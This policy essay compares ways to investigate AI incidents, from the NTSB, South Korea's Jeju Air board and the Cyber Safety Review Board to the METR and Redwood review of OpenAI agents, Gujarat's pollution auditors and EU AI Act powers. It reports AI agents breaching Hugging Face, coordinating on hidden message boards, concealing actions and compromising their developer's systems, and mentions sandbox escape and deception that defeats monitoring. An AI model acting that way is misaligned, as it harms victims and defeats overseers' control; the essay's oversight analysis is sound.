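The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it relies on the companies involved in a crash for technical help. Under its "party system", the aircraft manufacturer, the engine maker, the airline, the pilots' union and others can assign experts to the investigation. These experts help collect and examine the evidence, but NTSB staff write the analysis. Lawyers, insurers and people claiming damages may not take part.

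*Safety in the Skies* (2000), a review the NTSB commissioned from the research organisation RAND, found a built-in conflict of interest in having companies help with investigations. The companies that help the board most are often the ones that victims' families will sue, so they have reason to steer the inquiry away from their own mistakes. RAND recommended that the NTSB turn more often to universities and government laboratories for analysis independent of the manufacturers. It did not recommend excluding the companies, because the board needed their knowledge.

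The problem remained in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing had still not produced records of the work on the panel and that its system had overwritten the security footage of that work. In June the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation because the company had shared some with journalists, but such penalties can't recover lost footage.

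An AI board would depend on the developer even more. In an air crash inquiry, the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union all know a lot about the aircraft, and each has a motive to challenge a self-serving explanation from the others. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew much about the agent. The board would need early access to its own copy of the logs and to people able to search them.

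Members can have ties to the industry too. Federal law bars officials from taking part in matters that affect their own financial interests. The NTSB has five members and needs three to act, so it can usually work without one of them. But on an AI board with the same rule, recusals could stop an investigation if three members had worked for the same developer or owned shares in it. This is plausible because a few companies employ a large share of the people who understand frontier models.

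### The Jeju Air inquiry

Investigators who stay inside a ministry can end up having to investigate that ministry, as happened in South Korea. On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737 landed on its belly at Muan airport, ran off the end of the runway and hit a concrete structure that supported navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. South Korea's accident investigation board belonged to the transport ministry, which was also responsible for the airport and for the rules on what could stand near a runway.

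The board's chair was a former ministry official, and another member was a serving one. Both stepped aside in January 2025 after victims' families objected, but the rest of the staff still worked for the ministry. In July the board prepared to announce that the pilots had apparently shut down the less damaged engine. It cancelled the briefing after the families protested that it was blaming dead pilots and playing down the concrete structure.

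The finding about the engine may well be right. But in January 2026 an opposition politician released a simulation, commissioned by the board, which found that everyone might have survived if the structure had not been there. This result was more awkward for the ministry, and the board had not published it. The board may have been waiting to publish all its results together, but families could not tell, because the people deciding what to publish worked for a ministry that the results might embarrass.

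Lawmakers responded by moving the board to the prime minister's office. This removes the transport minister's control, but the prime minister helps run the same government and may be just as keen to avoid a scandal. The equivalent for an AI board would be moving it from the Commerce Department to the White House, which would help little if the president wanted to protect the developer.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

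The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks for the United States, had almost none of the NTSB's protections. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 and put it inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A senior DHS official chaired it, and its members came from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA, and from private companies. It had no subpoena power, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

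Even so, in April 2024 the board published a very critical report on Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and said Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also found that the company had published a theory about how the hackers got the key and left it uncorrected for months, despite having no good evidence for it. The board's deputy chair, who worked for Google, stepped aside from the review because Google competes with Microsoft.

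The report shows that a board with little formal independence can still be frank about one of the country's most valuable companies. It helped that senior officials were among the victims. The model of candour predicts more openness when so much of the harm is domestic, and the board's members may simply have been angry.

The board's handling of SolarWinds is less reassuring. In 2020, Russian hackers used updates to SolarWinds' network software to get into several federal agencies. Biden's order required the board to review that attack first, but it began with a different software flaw and never reviewed SolarWinds. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the hackers had also exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product, and that a Microsoft employee had warned the company about it years earlier. A review might have exposed Microsoft's problems before the email hack. DHS said that others had already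 studied SolarWinds in depth. But a review would also have had to examine why federal agencies, some with seats on the board, had missed the intrusion. There is no proof that this influenced the decision not to review the attack, but whoever chooses the cases can protect a company or an agency without changing any findings.

In January 2025, in the first days of Trump's second term, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telecoms companies. Four Democratic senators asked the department to reestablish the board, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*.

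A law would have made the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lasted less than four years, harder to abolish. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) proposed one, although the secretary would still have appointed the members from outside government, for two years at a time. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the board was not yet in its final form, noting that aviation investigators had needed from the 1920s to the 1970s to reach theirs.

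### Two bills for an AI board

The breaches of 2026 prompted two proposals for a successor. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. The table draws on *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) and on accounts in the trade publications Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov.

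| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Separate board that coordinates with the commerce secretary | Inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS |
| Appointment | President appoints five members for five years, Senate confirms; at most three from one party | Rules on membership; no appointing official reported |
| Removal and budget | No special protection reported | No special protection reported |
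| Choice of cases | Major incidents, near misses and failures of federal oversight | Majority vote, using published criteria |
| Evidence | Subpoenas | Rules on access to information; no subpoena power reported |
| Recusal | No rule reported | Conflict-of-interest rules |
| Separation from regulation | No regulatory power, no findings of fault | No regulatory power, no findings of liability |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | Oversight by Congress; no duty to publish reported |

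Markey's board is much closer to the NTSB. It could demand OpenAI's logs and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. Its link with the commerce secretary is a weakness, because the Commerce Department tests AI models and controls their export. The department's work on chips has also raised questions about who influences it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Commerce agents spent months investigating a Singapore company for suspected smuggling of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions.

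The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a different conflict of interest, because its board would sit inside CISA, which issues binding security directives to civilian federal agencies. ExecutiveGov reports that Luttrell's colleagues introduced another bill on the same day that would have CISA help those agencies secure the AI agents on their networks. If one of those agents later caused an incident, the board would have to judge CISA's advice. Trump has also nominated the security chief of Palantir, a large supplier of data and AI software to the government, to lead CISA, according to a headline linked from *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

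Requiring a majority vote to open a case could also be a problem. If the president's party held most of the seats, its members could refuse to open an embarrassing case without explaining why. It would be better to require the board to investigate any incident above a set threshold, as the NTSB must with air accidents, and to let two members open an investigation into a smaller one.

Neither bill clearly covers incidents abroad. Johnson describes Markey's board as reviewing breaches that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, while Infosecurity Magazine describes the other board as examining incidents that affect American organisations. The Medicare breach doesn't fit either description easily. Markey's board might review it as a near miss or as a sign of a wider weakness, but the Australian government would have no right to insist on a review.

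In July Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a more modest body, an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board that the commerce secretary would set up (U.S. Senate, 2026). The secretary and the heads of agencies such as CISA would choose its members, so the board would have even less protection from the executive than Markey's.

All of these bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them. The next Congress should be friendlier to Markey's bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But overriding a presidential veto normally takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to create a board that Trump opposed.

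### Can the president fire the investigators?

Formal protections like the NTSB's may not stop a president from firing board members. On 5 May 2025 Trump fired Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair and a Democrat, whose term ran until the end of 2026. Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents Brown, says he received no explanation and immediately lost access to his office and staff. The Senate voted 50 to 45 to confirm John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, as his replacement (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat*, 2026).

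In March 2026 Trump also fired Todd Inman, a Republican who had led the board's team at the scene of the Washington collision. The White House accused Inman of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. He denied it all and called the firing a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). The board had more than 1,000 open cases and, until DeLeeuw arrived, only three members, the minimum needed to approve a report.

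Brown sued. In its brief, Democracy Forward (2025) argued that Congress may protect members of an expert board that doesn't exercise substantial executive power. The judge put that argument on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case, but let Brown's racial discrimination claim go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Black Board Members Push for Constitutional Accountability*.

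In the similar case of *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held on 29 June that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without a reason. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect members of such independent commissions from being fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, in the majority's view, the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to him, and he must be able to dismiss them.

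The Court said the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. It chose not to define the limits of that power. On the same day it let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI board created in 2027 would lack.

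The NTSB's position is now weak, though not hopeless. It makes no binding rules, but it hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked, which looks like deciding cases. An AI board would not need to hear appeals, but its subpoena power would be a problem, because taking a company to court for refusing to hand over its logs is one of the things the Court listed.

Before Slaughter, a federal appeals court suggested that protection from removal might survive only for members of purely advisory bodies, National Law Review reports. The judges' example was the US Commission on Civil Rights, which can issue subpoenas but needs the attorney general, whom the president can fire, to ask a court to enforce them. An AI board could copy this arrangement to strengthen its members' claim to protection, but it would then depend on the administration whenever a developer refused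 to cooperate. After Slaughter, even members of a purely advisory body might lose their protection.

Congress has other ways to make interference harder. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before a board can act, or more than a simple majority for decisions. If the president's party held three of a board's five seats, a four-vote rule would force it to win over at least one member from the other side. That rule would work well for closing a case early but badly for opening one, since two members could block an investigation. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation points out that if a board needs a minimum number of members, a president can now stop it from acting by firing enough of them, as Trump had already done several times before the ruling.

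A bolder option is to put the investigators in the legislative branch. Congress did this in 2002 with the commission on the September 11 attacks. Congressional leaders appointed most of its members, and it could issue subpoenas and criticised the FBI and the CIA at length. The president can't simply fire members of such a body. But the body could not order developers to fix anything, and the majority party in Congress might use it mainly to attack the president. Democratic leaders have not ruled out a special House committee on AI, although Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs oppose it because they want to keep the subject for themselves.

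### Who would do the technical work?

A new board would need specialists quickly, and the obvious place to find them is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. CAISI has experience testing frontier models, but it is small. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, while the NTSB received about $140 million. OpenAI said it was spending $500,000 a day to search its own records, a rate at which $10 million would last 20 days. CAISI's budget may well have changed since 2024.

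Demand for CAISI's staff is growing too. In October, senators from both parties asked the administration to test models more rigorously, including for their ability to escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain a test (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft law from June, has a section devoted to CAISI, so Congress may give the centre a firmer legal basis.

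But the more models CAISI tests before release, the more often it would be investigating its own work. Its staff could explain to the board how they had tested a model, but somebody else should judge whether the tests were good enough. CAISI also relies on developers' willingness to share their models, which gives it a reason not to annoy them. A board would therefore need its own permanent technical staff and the right to hire university researchers when short of people.

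### Which conflicts can these rules cure?

The rules work best on conflicts of interest specific to one person or agency. Recusal and limits on shareholdings can deal with an investigator who would profit from a favourable report. If the board were moved out of the Commerce Department and CISA, investigators would not have to judge their own agency's tests or advice. A duty to investigate serious incidents would make them harder to ignore, and a duty to publish would make it harder to withhold the results.

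They also reduce the pressure to protect the national economy, because a board member doesn't have to make up lost tax revenue. In the model of candour, a government whose developer had harmed only foreigners published its finding only if the chance of exposure was above 0.75. If board members made the decision instead and felt a tenth of the government's loss, *L* would fall from 30 to 3 while *R* stayed at 40, and they would publish at any chance above 0.075. But if they feared that the president would fire them for publishing, they might feel half the government's loss, and the threshold would rise to 0.375. So the power to dismiss members can influence a report even if the president never uses it.

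Whatever independence a statute gives the board, its members would still be citizens of the home state, and many would sincerely want that state's companies to stay ahead of China's. Good procedure can expose a weak argument for leniency, but it can't remove an assumption that all the members share.

Classification on national security grounds is the biggest gap in a domestic investigator's independence. The president has broad control over what is classified, and the government's thresholds for testing cyber capabilities are already secret. A board could have security clearances, every log it asked for and freedom to reach its own conclusions, and still be unable to publish the findings that explained the failure. The NTSB seldom faces this problem, since most of what it investigates is civilian. The most serious frontier-model incidents are likely to be the ones that reveal most about what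 the models can do to an enemy's computers.

Congress could at least require the board to investigate serious harm that American systems cause abroad and to send its findings to the affected government. Australia would then have had a right to the findings on the Medicare breach. It would still have had to trust them, because Americans would have run the investigation, held the evidence and decided what to classify.

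## Are private reviewers more independent than governments?

A president can fire the members of a government board and classify what they find, but he has much less control over a private research organisation. Private reviewers also have no tax revenue to protect and don't rely on the developer's models for national defence. But they usually need the developer's permission to see the evidence. METR and Redwood Research got OpenAI's permission after the Hugging Face breach. They agreed terms eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, and published their report on 26 August 2026, two weeks before Senator Hawley opened his inquiry.

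### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms of their review in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood on a contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no fee, as is its policy, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

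OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using during training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. One question, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The two sides also agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, how well the company had investigated, and how good its planned fixes were. The reviewers didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour either.

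These are serious omissions for a safety investigation. The review examined the agents' conduct but very little of OpenAI's. METR had wanted a broader investigation. The day before it agreed to the terms, it published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Its central questions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, were what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

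The reviewers could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Locking the model down was a sensible precaution after it had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do so again.

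OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of the review's scope and terms. It limited the reviewers to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report to the company, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In response, the reviewers stated at the front of the report that, except where the text noted a redaction, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, whereas Australia published no report on the Medicare breach.

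### What the reviewers could establish

The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded what one agent did and thought. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for every agent that had used the main message board. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Random tracing like this lets outsiders test a company's selection of evidence without trusting it, but only within the records the company has supplied.

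The transcripts were far too long for the three reviewers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 5% or so of the agents in the attack had also run on that model, so the reviewers were relying on one of the two models they were investigating. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. The reviewers did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. OpenAI would presumably not have let them send its logs to a competitor's model instead.

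The reviewers were also frank about their incentives, explaining in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident. This affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

This conflict of interest has little to do with money. The reviewers' motive was largely public-spirited, because they wanted future incidents to have outside investigators too. A home government that goes easy on a developer to protect jobs or national defence also believes it is serving the public. A rule against personal profit would not remove the pressure in either case.

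Critics mostly objected to the terms of the review rather than to the reviewers. Hawley argued that the reviewers had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. He asked OpenAI for its agreements with them and an explanation of their restricted access. The review did not determine when OpenAI learned of the agents' behaviour (MeriTalk, 2026), so it could neither support nor refute Hawley's charge that the company had knowingly let the test continue. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) questioned why the reviewers had only six days on site.

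Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Those researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. If they are right, people with no special access found a sizeable part of the story that lay outside the terms OpenAI had set.

A narrow review can also help a company deflect broader questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* cites the work of METR and Redwood as a third-party assessment. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about the breach, it referred him to the same review, among other documents, and he told the company that this was insufficient. But the review also helped OpenAI's critics. Hawley relied on it in his letter for the number of agents involved and how they had coordinated, and without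 it Congress would have had little except OpenAI's own account.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best-documented problem with private auditors is that the companies they check usually choose and pay them. METR avoided this problem by refusing a fee. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens in the Indian state of Gujarat when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors.

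Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200, often less than it would have cost to take the measurements. This happened even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

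The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of them, 233 according to 3ie, a research funder that helped to pay for the study, for a new system with four parts:

- The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
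- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well the readings matched those of the engineers.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, engineers repeated some of the readings at these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both systems.

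Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many were suspiciously close to it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. They had good reason to, since the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and was now more likely to find out about them.

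Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully at the plants where someone other than the plant chose them, paid them and checked their work, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Gujarat's existing certification and rotation rules had not produced this improvement.

The experiment combined all four changes, so it can't show how much each contributed. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other industries, and AI differs in obvious ways. Nobody can rerun the Hugging Face breach the way an engineer can measure the same chimney again two weeks later. Two honest reviewers might also disagree about why an agent misbehaved, while an engineer can compare two pollution readings directly.

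### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for AI auditing. It proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and that they examine the whole company rather than one model at a time. An auditor who checked only a company's public chatbot might miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally, like the one in the Hugging Face breach. The plan's four levels of assurance describe how confident an auditor can be in the findings.

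| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks or a few months; can query the model and read some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already, in January 2026 |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, decision records and staff | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
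| 3. High | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several separate teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 about $1 million or more. Staffing could be harder than funding, since they estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on assessing the safety of frontier models from outside the companies.

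Developers and auditors would negotiate these levels with ordinary audits in mind, so the Hugging Face review doesn't fit any of them. It was shorter than a level 1 audit, but the reviewers saw records that a level 1 auditor normally wouldn't see. But the plan calls for extra reviews after serious incidents, and an auditor who already knew the company could start one much faster than a new team.

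Auditors have no subpoena power, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. This works well in a routine audit, where the company needs a favourable report to reassure its customers or insurers. But after an incident, a developer with something serious to hide might well prefer a vague complaint about withheld records to a precise account of their contents.

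The plan would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit and make staff wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. A separate body would supervise the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The paper's many co-authors include staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI models and could expect more work if governments adopted the plan. The plan includes some of what worked in Gujarat, but it is weakest on who chooses the auditor.

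| What changed in Gujarat | METR and Redwood's review | Brundage and colleagues' plan |
|---|---|---|
| The company no longer chose the auditor | OpenAI invited the reviewers and set the scope | Standard contracts to discourage shopping for a lenient auditor; independently selected teams only at level 4 |
| A central fund paid | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Someone other than the company pays from level 3 |
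| Others repeated the work without warning | Nobody repeated it | A supervisory body inspects audits |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No | No bonus, but auditors could lose their accreditation |

Brundage and colleagues did not settle on a way to pay auditors. They considered insurers, a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator, and wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. Insurers have a reason not to underestimate risks, because they lose money when they do. But that reason only covers harm they might have to pay for, which could exclude much of the harm in countries where victims can't easily sue.

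### Who would hire the auditors?

Developers still hire their own reviewers. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September provides for an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that broke its promise to appoint an auditor would face no legal penalty.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its internal models. The company described this as meeting its commitments under the accord, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi. In September Altman had gone further, promising evaluators the same access as employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member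 of the assessors' teams and decide which OpenAI staff they may talk to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. METR's assessment will be narrower than the one it proposed in October.

Some of the terms are better than those of the Hugging Face review. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material weakens its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI therefore keeps a good deal of control over the evidence, but readers can learn when it has used that control.

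Goodfire's role is more awkward because, Mother Jones reports, it will use its own software to monitor OpenAI's training, correct unwanted behaviour and improve the models. If it then assessed those models, it would partly be judging its own work, much as CAISI would if it investigated a model it had tested for the US government. The plan by Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting.

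State legislators in Illinois (SB 315) and California (SB 813 and AB 1405) have tried to regulate private auditors. An early version of AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and let people report their misconduct. These measures are useful, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too. An early version of SB 813 would have gone further by letting the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage.

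Such a defence would encourage developers to accept audits, but it would also make a lenient auditor much more valuable to them. If a developer could choose among several certifying bodies, they would compete for its business, as Gujarat's auditors did. The defence could also discourage lawsuits, and so reduce the disclosure of internal records that lawsuits bring.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would let developers pay their evaluators. Companies in most countries pay for financial audits this way, and it would let the number of evaluators grow without waiting for public money or donations. But in Gujarat, the regulator, auditors and factories all agreed that the same arrangement was producing unreliable reports. METR already holds itself to a stricter standard than the bill would require. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and somebody else could assign an evaluator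 to each company. This small change would remove much of the problem.

### Boeing's own inspectors

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, likened OpenAI's part in the inquiry to Boeing investigating itself. Boeing has for years helped certify its own aircraft, which is a similar arrangement, though it applies before accidents rather than after them. The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company picked and managed them itself.

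The FAA left Boeing to approve much of the safety work on the 737 MAX, including work on new software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who did this approval work reported undue pressure. Later in 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work and made managers who interfere with them liable to fines.

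METR's and Redwood's staff were much more independent of OpenAI than these engineers were of Boeing, because OpenAI did not employ them or decide their promotions. But the reviewers' position was weaker in that no agency backed them, and OpenAI could have declined to invite them back after the first two days. Boeing's engineers worked under federal law for an agency that could take the work back or refuse to certify the aircraft.

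The FAA's experience is also a warning to governments that hope private auditors will make up for a shortage of public experts. Someone in government still has to know enough to recognise a bad audit. If most people with that expertise join private auditors, which can usually pay more, the government will find it harder and harder to check the auditors' work.

### How much is distance from the government worth?

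Private reviewers avoid several of a home government's conflicts of interest. For example, if officials had missed a warning when they tested a model, private reviewers could report that without embarrassing their own department. They can also start quickly, since they don't need a new law or a board vote.

But the developer's home government can still limit what private reviewers see. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. The June controls on Anthropic's models covered even the company's own foreign employees, so an Australian reviewer would presumably have needed a licence too. Reviewers would also need security clearances from the government to examine anything classified. Most private reviewers also come from the developers' side of any international dispute. The eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards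 for this work, are all in the United States or the United Kingdom.

The lack of legal powers is a bigger problem. OpenAI could have prevented the review by turning METR and Redwood away, and they could not have stopped it from deleting its logs. They also had no public mandate. Neither Hugging Face nor Australia, the victim of an earlier breach, had a right to put questions to them. Nobody had to act on their findings or even reply to them, whereas the transportation secretary must reply to the NTSB.

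In the model of candour, a developer's control over publication can affect whether its home government discloses a finding. In the original example, the government disclosed only if the chance of exposure was above 0.25, and domestic pressure alone provided 0.15. Suppose that private reviewers have a 0.5 chance of discovering the finding, but the developer's control over scope and redactions keeps four out of five such findings out of their report. The reviewers then have only a 0.1 chance of exposing it. The total chance of exposure is 1 − (0.85 × 0.9), or about 0.24, so the government still does not disclose. If the developer could suppress only half of the findings, the total would be about 0.36 and the government would do better to disclose. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that better publication terms could achieve as much as a larger team or a longer visit.

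A public authority could supply the missing powers. It could choose the reviewers, pay them from a common fund and publish their report, and it could order the developer to admit them and preserve its logs. MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that the coalition that wrote to the White House in July wanted something close to this. The Gujarat audits worked in much the same way. A court had made them compulsory, and the regulator received the reports and could shut down a plant that broke the rules.

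If the home government appointed the reviewers, the original conflict of interest would return. Gujarat's auditors became more independent of the factories because the state regulator, which wanted accurate readings, backed a system that stopped factories from choosing their own auditors. A home government that wanted to protect its developer could choose reviewers it expected to be lenient, or give them a narrow list of questions. Randomly assigning reviewers from a published list of qualified teams would make it difficult to select lenient ones. Narrow questions are harder to prevent, unless the law lets reviewers widen the scope themselves or gives affected states a right to add questions.

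## Can a supranational body investigate without the home government's help?

A home government that appoints private reviewers can give them legal powers, but it can also pick lenient reviewers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has powers over American developers that don't come from the US government. It is a supranational body, an institution above the state that acts under powers its member states have given it. In data protection, the European Data Protection Board could overrule Ireland's regulator only after that regulator had investigated, but under the AI Act the Commission can run the inquiry itself.

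### What the Commission can demand

These powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations.

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious injury, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. This definition excludes most near misses. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, goes further by giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity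 breach involving their model. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it at least 24 days sooner than it did.

*Article 91*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission request a developer's safety documents without waiting for a report. It can also request any other information it needs to check compliance, which could include an agent's logs. Each request sets a deadline and states the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

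If the answers are not enough, or if the European Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

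METR and Redwood had much weaker access when they reviewed the Hugging Face breach, and could not query the main model. The EU rules require developers to remove technical constraints that would materially impede an evaluation, so if the Act covered that model, OpenAI would have found it harder to withhold it from the Commission.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The rules don't automatically exclude them, but the Commission would have to weigh those agreements before appointing either. The criteria concern ties to companies and don't mention ties to governments, which matter just as much when the dispute is between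 countries.

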